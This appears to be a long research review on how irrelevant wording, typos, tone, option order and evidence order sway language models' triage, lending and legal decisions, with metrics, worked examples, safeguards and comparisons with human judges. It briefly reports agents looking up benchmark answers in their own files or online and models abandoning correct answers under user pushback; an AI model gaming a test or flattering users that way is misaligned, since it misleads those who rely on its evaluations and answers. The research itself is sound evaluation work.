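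Nine points is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 shift in probability. The formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give for their measure implies that, for any yes-or-no answer, the excess flip rate on a case equals the squared change in the probability of "yes". Squaring makes a small change look even smaller. If typos lowered the chance of being told to call the clinic from 70% to 60%, the excess would be only one point, yet ten fewer patients in every 100 would get that advice. A study of unequal treatment should therefore report the change in probability next to the excess flip rate.

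A high baseline can also hide sensitivity. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a coherence grader both through direct requests and inside an agent program that sent items in batches.

| How the grader ran | Agreement on exact repeats | Agreement after rewording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Inside the agent program | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 points |

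The grader was less consistent on both measures inside the agent program, but the smaller difference there makes it look steadier. When a grader's answers often change on repeats, its agreement has less room to fall. The researchers therefore do not interpret any result where agreement on repeats is below 90%. This limit is a judgement call, and applying it raises their coherence estimate from 15.8 to 18.1 points, so they report both estimates.

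Lowering the temperature reduces random variation in the baseline, but it can also change the effect being measured. Suppose one wording gives "call the clinic" a probability of 60% and another gives it 40%. At temperature 1, the excess flip rate is four points. At temperature 0, it is 100 points, because the first wording always produces "call the clinic" and the second never does.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B compared pairs of answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement between repeats from 35% to 0.6%, but raised disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 points. Temperature is part of the system being tested, so neither setting gives the true sensitivity, and a hospital should test at the temperature it will use with patients. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise advises against lowering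 the temperature just to reduce noise in a test.

Running each wording only once or twice causes a different error if the tester then compares the share of "yes" answers between wordings, because chance differences in those shares look like an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by sending Qwen identical prompts under different labels. With two runs of each, the usual estimate of the effect was about four points, although the true effect was zero. Their correction, which compares only separate runs with one another, brought the estimate close to zero. It also reversed whether Qwen3.6 or Gemma-3 appeared more sensitive to wording. Subtracting a repeat baseline from a flip rate works on the same principle as this correction.

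Running each question more times has diminishing returns. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. In that example, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, running it four times cuts the variance by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond about four runs, a tester who wants a more precise average will usually do better to add new cases than more runs.

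### A worked example with 400 decisions

In a hypothetical test, a model reads 400 messages, each from a different patient, and decides yes or no whether the patient needs to see a doctor. It gets 320 decisions right, judged against answers clinicians had already agreed on. Rerunning the same messages changes 20 decisions, while adding typos changes 60. For simplicity, the example assumes that rerunning the misspelt messages would also change 20.

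Of the 60 changes, 30 turn a right decision wrong and 30 turn a wrong decision right. Suppose that 18 of the 30 new errors keep patients who need a doctor from seeing one, and the other 12 send patients to a doctor needlessly.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | cases that flip ÷ all cases | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% |
| Repeat baseline | cases that flip on a rerun ÷ all cases | 20 ÷ 400 = 5% |
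| Excess flip rate | flip rate − repeat baseline | 15% − 5% = 10 points |
| Harmful flip rate | harmful flips ÷ all cases | 18 ÷ 400 = 4.5% |
| Spread between wordings | best accuracy − worst accuracy | 80% − 80% = 0 points |
| Accuracy ratio | accuracy with the perturbation ÷ original accuracy | 80% ÷ 80% = 1 |

The last two measures detect nothing. Some versions of the ratio discard further information. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio at 1, so any perturbation that raises accuracy counts as no change.

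McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, also shows no difference in accuracy in the example. It uses only the cases that changed. If b decisions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the example, the statistic is (30 − 30)² ÷ 60 = 0. If 45 decisions had become wrong and only 15 right, the flip rate would still be 15%, but accuracy would fall by 7.5 points and the statistic would be 15.

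The test detects changes that go mostly in one direction. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) used it and a related test on agents that operate a computer, after making cosmetic changes to their surroundings. Claude's net loss of 20 tasks was significant, while GPT-5's net loss of ten was not. The test helps show whether an agent gets worse, but a non-significant result does not mean that the same tasks succeeded each time.

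The same test can detect the flips if the tester records, for each of the 400 messages, whether the decision changed on the rerun and whether it changed with typos. Then b is the number that changed only with typos, and c is the number that changed only on the rerun. The statistic depends on how many of the 20 messages that changed on the rerun also changed with typos, as 60 did in total, but it always lies between 20 and 40, far above 3.84. The excess flip rate is ten points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14 points.

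### Which way, and how harmful?

An excess flip rate counts both changes that improve an answer and changes that make it worse. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied this problem with messages that push back on a model's answer. They replayed each conversation with and without the pushback, about 760,000 times in all across eleven models. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Two such models could have the same flip rate, even though a doctor would want to use only the first.

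How models ranked also depended on the kind of pushback. Models that often changed their answers when a user asserted the opposite did not reliably do so when a user merely challenged them. Deployers should therefore report results for each kind of perturbation before averaging them.

In triage, a wrong change can mean missed care or unnecessary care. Gourabathina and colleagues reported these errors separately in their 2026 comparison with physicians. Most of the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and the perturbations often increased the excess. In the 2025 experiment, misspelt and reworded messages shifted the models' recommendations, on average, towards staying at home. The two experiments used different models and mostly different cases, so it isn't safe to assume that a new model will shift in either direction.

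Deciding which changes are harmful takes clinical judgement. Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to label 75 changed answers. One called 17.3% harmful and the other 33.3%, but both called the same answer harmful in only ten cases (13.3%). A program that searched for words such as "cancer", "sepsis" and "stroke" flagged two of the 75, because it missed harmful changes of treatment when no option named a grave illness. Many of the edits had altered clinical facts, so the 13.3% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for edits that only add typos or change the tone. Because the clinicians' labels differed so much, measuring a harmful flip rate requires at least two trained reviewers, and the results should include each reviewer's figure as well as the share that both called harmful.

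The harmful flip rate needs its own baseline. If four of the 20 changes on the rerun in the worked example were harmful, the excess harmful flip rate is (18 − 4) ÷ 400, or 3.5 percentage points.

Even that figure overstates how many additional patients typos would injure, because some flips correct a dangerous mistake. Suppose ten of the 30 corrections send patients to a doctor when the clean message would have wrongly left them at home. Typos wrongly keep 18 other patients at home, so the net increase is eight. A safety manager forecasting injuries needs the net figure. The 18 patients who got worse advice because of their spelling can still object, since the ten corrections went to other people.

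### How many cases are enough?

Finding no flips in a small test is weak evidence that flips are rare. Drug-safety specialists face the same problem when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, which they use in this situation. If an event does not occur in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. With no flips in 300 cases, the limit is about 1%, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

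For a clinic that handles 100,000 messages a year, an upper limit of 1% on the flip rate still allows 1,000 flips a year. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires testing 3,000 cases without a flip.

The rule works only if the tests are independent, and tests on paraphrases of the same case are not. Suppose a tester writes ten paraphrases of each of 30 cases and sees no flips in the 300 tests. If the paraphrases of a case always behaved alike, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the limit would be 10%. Usually the results are only partly correlated. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of paraphrases per case and r is the correlation between their results. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55 independent cases, and the limit is about 5.5%.

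Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so 100 questions with ten runs each are not 1,000 independent observations.

The usual corrections can fail when a test has few cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating confidence intervals on simulated tests with grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width across different sample sizes.

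Models can form groups as well. Of the 25 graders in JudgeSense, seven came from one developer, and related models may share training data and tendencies. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. JudgeSense used two points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice, a threshold chosen after some results had been seen. The losses on all four tasks clearly exceeded this threshold before the adjustment for related models, but only those on coherence and accuracy did afterward. By contrast, allowing for items from the same source document hardly changed the results.

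Detecting a small excess takes more cases than detecting a large one. With a repeat baseline of 5%, about 150 independent cases give an 80% chance of detecting an excess of ten percentage points. For an excess of two points, the tester may need about 2,300 cases. Both figures assume that the cases that flip on a rerun are not the ones that flip under perturbation, so fewer cases would be needed if the two groups overlap. Harmful flips are rarer than flips overall, so a test large enough to measure flips may be too small to measure harmful ones.

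### Average, worst-case and realistic changes

A tester who tries several wordings of each case can report average accuracy or worst-case accuracy. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for both. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all cases and wordings. Worst-case accuracy is the share of cases answered correctly under every wording. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 cases correctly under all twelve wordings, 13 wrongly under all twelve, and the other 27 correctly under half of them. Its average accuracy is 73.5% and its worst-case accuracy is 60%.

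Adding another wording can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so two models are comparable only if they faced the same wordings. Chance also lowers the score. A model that answered each question correctly 98% of the time, whatever the wording, would still get at least one of twelve runs wrong on about 22% of questions. The worst result across twelve wordings should therefore be compared with the worst result from twelve runs of a single wording.

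A realistic test weights each perturbation by how often it occurs. If a fifth of a clinic's messages contain typos like those in the worked example, the ten-point excess adds about two points to the flip rate across all messages. The clinic can take both the frequencies and the typos from its own archive. Tone is harder to test this way because the archive has no calm version of an anxious patient's message. In both triage experiments, language models wrote the changes of tone.

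The three arguments against deployment call for different measures. The argument from unequal treatment depends on the excess flip rate for each group (or the full flip rate, if the objection is to arbitrary decisions), the direction of the changes, and the shift in probability. Average accuracy and the accuracy ratio are poor evidence for it. A worst-case measure is relevant when people can choose wording that favours them, like the insurer and the policyholder who each ask a court's model a favourable question.

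For the argument from test validity, the important measures are how much scores vary between wordings, how stable model rankings are, and the share of questions a model gets right under every wording. The wordings need not be common in practice, as long as they are fair versions of the same exam question.

A test meant to predict failures must, above all, be realistic. It should measure the net change in harmful errors under perturbations that occur as often as they do in the clinic or the bank. A worst-case score would greatly overstate the expected number of failures, since most people do not happen to choose the wording that causes the most errors.

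## Do newer models and technical safeguards reduce it?

Whether a safeguard works depends partly on why the answer changed. Researchers have proposed several causes, some with much better evidence than others.

Models may be biased towards certain positions or labels. Researchers can test this directly by moving the same content around, so the evidence is fairly good. For example, eight of the 20 model configurations that ruled on split appeals significantly favoured the party in one position. MedGemma chose option A for 45.9% of the exam questions that Sadanandan and Behzadan gave it, although A was right for only 32.2%. When the prompt included three worked examples, it chose A for 76%. How models acquire these biases is less clear. Research reviewed in Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) suggests that models favour answers that are common among the prompt's examples, appear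 late in the prompt, or use common words.

Models may also associate a writing style with a social group and treat the writer accordingly. Tripathy and Buckmann found traces of race inside models, which gives this idea some support. But in Jev, the system that Priest could examine most closely, consistent effects of style explained very little of the instability. The experiments with misspelt medical messages do not show whether the models inferred anything about the patients from their spelling.

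Some cases may be so close to the boundary between two answers that almost any change tips them. This would explain why mortgage decisions changed most for weak applicants. It also fits Sadrieh's tests of four open models, where on average 54% of the variation in a model's results on the same example came from the interaction between the wording and the example. A wording that helped with one example could hurt with another, and few wordings were consistently best or worst. But closeness to the boundary cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual ruling in 97% of runs on the split appeals, yet it changed the winner in 18% of reversals. Closeness also doesn't explain why changes would favour one group or position.

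### Have newer models become steadier?

Making models larger did not solve the problem in older families. Sadrieh cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose from 0.133 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the largest. The largest model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison across model generations, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools over several steps, on two benchmarks, neither of them medical or legal. GAIA has 165 research questions that may require web searches or reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 airline tasks with verified answers.

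GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, imitating how people type. One begins "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is" and ends with "pls". The researchers score prompt robustness as an accuracy ratio capped at 1, where 1 means no loss. They report modest improvements in the latest models and large differences between models.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table combines its pages on Google's models, GAIA, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

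| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.84 |
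| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.92 |

The newest models in the table generally lose less accuracy than their predecessors, but the losses can still be large. On τ-bench, casual wording cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 82% to about 69%, which gives it a score of 0.84. High accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. Among the four most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.77 to 0.96.

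Small differences on τ-bench mean little, because one task out of 26 accounts for almost four percentage points. A weak model can also have a high ratio. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1.00 on τ-bench while failing four fifths of the tasks.

GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on τ-bench too, but its results varied even when the wording stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation separately. If an agent completes a task in a share p of identical runs, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². The probability that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), which is half of one minus the score. GPT-5.5's average scores of 0.83 on τ-bench and 0.60 on GAIA therefore imply that two identical runs differ in whether they succeed at least 8% and 20% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 on GAIA, so GPT-5.5 was hardly more consistent there, although it was far more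 accurate.

Rewording usually hurt results more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, the same misreading can send the agent on a different web search, and the error then grows with each step. A triage form with four levels of urgency may similarly be safer than an open conversation, although nobody can infer how much safer from airline bookings.

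Two studies with later models also suggest that rewording has small effects on some tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. Across 262 reworded questions, no model's average choice shifted by a statistically reliable amount, though this doesn't show how many individual answers flipped. In the insurance benchmark that included GPT-5.6 Sol, only a small share of rule judgments changed when they should have stayed the same. A hospital or law firm therefore has reason to expect a recent model to be steadier than GPT-4, but it can't assume the problem has gone away.

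### Voting across option orders

A deployer can vote across option orders by asking the same question several times with the choices rearranged, matching each answer to its original label and taking the most common one. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried this with four orders on 1,000 questions, using the smaller MedGemma. The vote was right 49.0% of the time, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order.

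This gain of about four points requires four times as many calls to the model. It also looks smaller compared with MedGemma's score of 47.6% on the full set of 4,183 questions in their original order. The placement of the correct answers may have raised that score, since A was the correct answer more often than any other option and MedGemma favoured A.

Taking a majority vote across several wordings of a question can make a wrong answer more stable. Suppose a model must decide whether a patient needs to go to hospital, and it gives the right answer under 40% of possible wordings. A vote over 25 wordings chosen at random will be right only about 15% of the time. Voting therefore raises the chance of wrong advice from 60% to about 85%, even though two votes will disagree only 26% of the time, compared with 48% for two single answers.

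Voting also cannot settle some disputes. Two parties can be presented in only two orders, so if reversing the order changes the winner, the vote is tied. The court can then detect the problem but needs another way to decide the case.

### Reading the option probabilities

A deployer can ignore the written reply and read the probability that the model gives to each option letter. With this method, MedGemma's accuracy on the same 4,183 questions rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, and the letters it chose matched the distribution of right answers much more closely. The method takes little compute because the model computes only one token.

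Much of this gain may come from reading the model's answers correctly. At temperature 0 and with the same prompt, the two methods should differ only when the reply began with something other than an option letter and a program had to search the text for one. Sadanandan and Behzadan list failures in that search as one possible explanation. If that is right, part of MedGemma's apparent preference for A also came from the program. They report no flip rate for the more accurate method, so its higher accuracy does not show that its answers depend less on option order.

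The larger MedGemma scored 64.5% with option probabilities. The paper compares this with 38.2% for its written answers, but those were to a different set of questions, about research abstracts, so the 26-point difference is not reliable evidence about the method.

A model's probabilities also depend on how the answer choices are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a correction that scores several phrasings of each choice and keeps the best. The correction narrowed the score gaps under study by 1.5 to 2.5 points on school science questions. It also narrowed gaps between English and Spanish versions of the tests for four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, so fairly large models still depend on phrasing.

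Another correction, contextual calibration, estimates a model's general bias towards each answer. As Sadrieh describes it, the deployer gives the model an empty case, such as "N/A", and adjusts later probabilities to offset any bias in the result. The deployer must repeat the estimate for each new setting. The method can remove a general bias towards answer A, but it can't correct for wording that affects only some cases.

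These methods don't suit every product. A model's programming interface may not expose the probabilities, so a deployer should check before choosing a method that needs them. Rabanser and colleagues write that the interfaces for models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't expose them, but Purushothama and colleagues used GPT-4's first-token probabilities in their insurance study. A doctor who wants an explanation will still need the written reply.

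### Cleaning up the input

Normalising the input means converting every message to a standard form before the model reads it. A simple program can delete extra spaces and make capitalisation uniform. If two messages differ only in spacing or capitals, they become identical, and any remaining difference between the answers is part of the repeat baseline, the variation that occurs when the same message is sent more than once.

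If a clinic converts every message to a standard form before it reaches the model, the choice of form matters. In Gourabathina's 2025 experiment, messages typed entirely in lower case led to more advice to stay at home. Converting every message to lower case would treat patients more equally, but it might also mean that more of them are told to stay at home. The clinic should test the accuracy of several standard forms before choosing one.

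Typos are harder to remove safely. A spelling corrector could turn a misspelt "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, into "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. Keeping the original message next to the corrected one would let a nurse catch the mistake, but if the model also saw the original, the typos could affect its answer again.

Language models can also be used to standardise tone. Priest's plain, polite rewrites reduced the gaps between groups in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but did not detectably make individual decisions more consistent. Rewriting can also add variation, since Jev's answers depended far more on which model had rewritten a complaint than on the social style.

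A deployer can also search for a better prompt. Sadrieh reviews programs that replace influential words or revise a prompt until it withstands small changes to the input. The deployer has to repeat the search for each task. Since one wording is rarely best for every example, even a well-chosen prompt will leave some cases unstable.

### Removing names and other labels

Removing a name or a stated race keeps the model from responding to it directly. In the mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals was much smaller when only a name suggested race than when the file stated it, which gives a rough idea of the possible benefit.

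Deleting a person's ethnicity or sex from a file may not hide it. An address, first language or church membership may suggest ethnicity, and a medical history often reveals sex. In Gourabathina's experiment, deleting the patient's sex did not remove the gaps between patients the models inferred to be men and women, although differences in the patients' complaints may explain them.

Deletion can also remove relevant facts, such as a patient's sex when pregnancy might explain the symptoms. A bank has less need for an applicant's name when assessing a loan, so removing it loses little useful information. The bank should still keep a separate record of protected characteristics where the law allows, because it can't otherwise check whether the remaining signals disadvantage a group.

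### Training for consistency

Developers can train a model on many wordings of each task. Some methods also penalise it when its answers or internal representations differ between wordings. Sadrieh compared several of these methods on four models from two families and found that they often raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce variation on individual examples. Gains in consistency on the training material did not carry over to new data. A hospital that trained a model on its own message templates might therefore get consistent answers until it changed the templates.

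Part of the difficulty is that different wordings can require conflicting changes to the model. The training program calculates how to adjust the model's parameters for each wording, then averages the adjustments. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, the adjustments for at least two wordings went in opposite directions. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the adjustments.

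One of Sadrieh's alternatives, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments, finds the prevailing direction for each parameter and averages only the adjustments that agree with it. Another, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When Sadrieh retrained all of a model's parameters, both methods nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

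That is the largest reduction among these training methods, but about half the variation remains, and the tests covered general language tasks. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and the computing power to retrain them. A clinic that rents a commercial model can't do this itself, but it can ask the developer for test results on wordings not used in training.

### Checking the answer against formal rules

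Chen and colleagues built LexGuard to check GPT-5.2's reading of a criminal case against formal statutes. It made the model's choice of legal articles steadier when an attack added misleading text, but most answers still changed. An average case took 107 seconds, which may be acceptable for a criminal file but is slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

The method seems especially useful when statutes have similar conditions, as those on theft and fraud do. When at least one of a group of similar statutes applied, LexGuard selected exactly the right ones in 89% of cases, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 alone.

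These gains depended on the logic program. Chen and colleagues scored how well each system found the right specific articles without adding wrong ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the full LexGuard system scored 79, GPT-5.2 alone 70, and LexGuard without its logic program 61. Adding the simulated lawyers without the formal check therefore gave worse results than using GPT-5.2 alone.

The language model still has to extract the facts, so if irrelevant wording makes it miss a detail, the program will apply the law correctly to an incomplete case. Chen and colleagues also limit the system to statutes. It doesn't handle case law or deliberately open standards, such as whether someone acted reasonably, which is where many disputes arise. The system would be better suited to a bank's lending limits or an insurer's list of exclusions.

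### Sending unstable cases to a person

A deployer can run several versions of a case through the model and send the case to a person if the answers disagree. Sadanandan and Behzadan proposed this for MedGemma but did not test whether it would catch the dangerous mistakes.

In the worked example of 400 messages, the model got 80 of the clean messages wrong, and adding typos changed 60 answers. If the clinic ran both versions and sent those 60 cases to a nurse, the nurse would see 30 of the 80 original mistakes, along with 30 cases that the model had originally answered correctly. The nurse would not see the other 50 mistakes, because the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions.

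Asking a model to rate its own confidence costs less but is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Ratings were somewhat more useful on GAIA. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but a clinic needs to know which answers about individual patients are likely to be wrong.

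Referral also takes staff time, and it helps only if the reviewer is more consistent than the model or can get more information. A nurse can phone the patient and ask about the rash, but a clerk who sees only the same badly typed message may be influenced by the typing too.

### Why test the whole system?

Patients and customers rarely use a model by itself. A form collects their details, other programs may shorten or rewrite the text, and the product may display only part of the reply. Each step can reduce or increase the system's sensitivity to irrelevant details.

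Steps meant to improve a model's answers can make them worse. Adding three worked examples to MedGemma's prompt lowered its accuracy by 11.9 points and increased its preference for option A. Shortening documents can also be risky. In the same study, MedGemma answered questions about research abstracts with 44.5% accuracy when given one half of each abstract and 13.8% when given the other half, compared with 34.5% when given no abstract.

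The paper's methods section and results table indicate that the model did better with the last half of the text, but its discussion says the first half worked better and recommends that deployers cut text from the end. The model also did much better with only a study's results than with only its background, and results usually come later in an abstract. A deployer that followed the recommendation without testing it might therefore delete the more useful half.

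Faults in the software that runs an agent can also distort a test. Princeton researchers audited the program that ran the GAIA agents and found that a missing component had made them fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. Agents could also find the benchmark's answers in their own files or online. An agent that looks up the answer may appear robust to rewording because it never has to solve the task. The researchers fixed these faults before publishing the final results.

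A deployer should therefore enter its counterfactual pairs where a patient or customer would type them and compare the final advice or decisions. If the flip rate is too high, testing each step separately can show which one is responsible. The deployer should repeat the full test after any fix, because a new filter can reduce one kind of sensitivity and introduce another.

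## Are human professionals less affected by irrelevant details?

A clinic that refers cases to a nurse when the model's answer is unstable assumes that the patient's spelling affects the nurse less than the model. Refusing to deploy a model often relies on the same assumption, because a person then makes the decision instead. If typos changed 8% of the model's answers and 12% of the nurses', rejecting the model would mean that spelling affected more patients.

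The relevant comparison is with the service people would otherwise get, and sometimes no professional is available. A patient who writes at night may get no reply until morning, and someone with a small claim may never find a lawyer. An erratic model isn't automatically better than nothing, because a worried patient who gets no reply may go to hospital, but may stay at home if a model wrongly reassures them.

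### Sympathy and precedent

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces the appeal to a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who took the same test behaved much like GPT-4o.

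In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal. The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The deliberately weak precedent had no detectable effect. With only about 16 judges per defendant, the true gap could plausibly be from about 15 to 75 points.

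A larger experiment, by contrast, found no evidence that sympathy for either side affected judges' decisions. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case in which they had to work out which state's law applied. The judges tended to favour the plaintiff whichever party was more sympathetic, according to the researchers' summary in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*. Many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, as Klerman and Spamann noted in a 2021 draft.

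Posner and Saran later gave this problem to GPT-5 and other models in *Silicon Formalism*. Posner said in a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the models applied the rules with complete consistency and without mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. This is good evidence that the models can apply a known rule accurately, but much weaker evidence about the effect of irrelevant details, because sympathy had not detectably affected the judges in this case. Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may also have been legitimate, because half of the experiment used an open-ended standard. That standard asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which leaves room for discretion.

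Other experiments do suggest that sympathy affects rulings on questions of law. In one, described by researchers on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges considered a jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate. The judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would cover all inmates.

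Some lawyers see this responsiveness as a virtue. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's argument that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must also think professionals judge better than GPT-4o. But professionals could judge better overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's character. If sympathy were a proper ground for the war crimes rulings, the judges could have cited it, but Spamann and Kloehn found that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

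### The order of the evidence

GPT-4o was less consistent when researchers changed the order of the evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials they gave only a final rating, and in the other half they also gave one after the first passage. The researchers ran 720 trials per model and compared the results with 715 ratings from an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

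| Who gave the rating | Ratings requested | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Midway and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Midway and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Midway and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

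People and both models gave more weight to the evidence they saw last. The order of the evidence moved GPT-4o's ratings by about 1.5 points, people's by 1.3 and GPT-5.2's by 0.4, averaged over the two procedures. These are shifts on a rating scale, so they don't measure how many verdicts would change.

Giving a midway rating pushed people's final ratings further towards the latest evidence, but it raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders of evidence. A prosecutor's office that asked GPT-4o for a preliminary view before sending it the defence material might therefore get a higher final rating than if it had sent everything at once.

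Instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its effect by about 0.3 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled its effect. Such instructions may work no better on people. Bessis and colleagues cite an experiment by Costabile and Klein in which jurors were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came late, even though they had been told to withhold judgment until they had heard everything.

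The comparison has several weaknesses. The people read the cases in Polish and the models read them in English. The models had to reply with only a number, so the results may not hold when a model writes out its reasoning first. The human averages also mix professionals with laypeople.

### Why might a model resist sympathy but not order?

No experiment has varied both features in the same case, so any explanation is tentative. One difference is that sympathy comes from the content of the text, and a model can learn how much weight lawyers say it deserves. Posner's explanation is that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges leave the defendant's character out of their reasons, a model that learns from them will tend to leave it out too.

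Changing the order of the passages adds no statement for the model to disregard. Bessis and colleagues suggest that later statements in ordinary writing often update or conclude what came before, so a model may have learned to give them more weight. They did not test this explanation. Reversing the passages also changed each one's position in the prompt, so the effect could simply be a preference for text near the end of the prompt.

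The tasks also differ. Precedent can settle an appeal, but no rule determines how far an alibi should lower a guilt rating from 7. As with weak mortgage applications, a small influence has more effect when the answer is uncertain. If an irrelevant detail multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.65, a probability of 50% rises to about 62%, but a probability of 98% rises only to about 99%. GPT-4o might seem unaffected by sympathy only because the precedent had already settled its answer.

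*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) also fits this account. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Prompting the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, so how little sympathy affects their decisions depends partly on the instructions.

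Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models more open-ended questions, and they did respond to social details. They rated a student 0.5 to 1.9 points more trustworthy and moral on a nine-point scale after a classmate broke her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people in earlier research. They also awarded employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation for discrimination when the employer was prestigious, compared with 3 times as much for people. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it had affected people.

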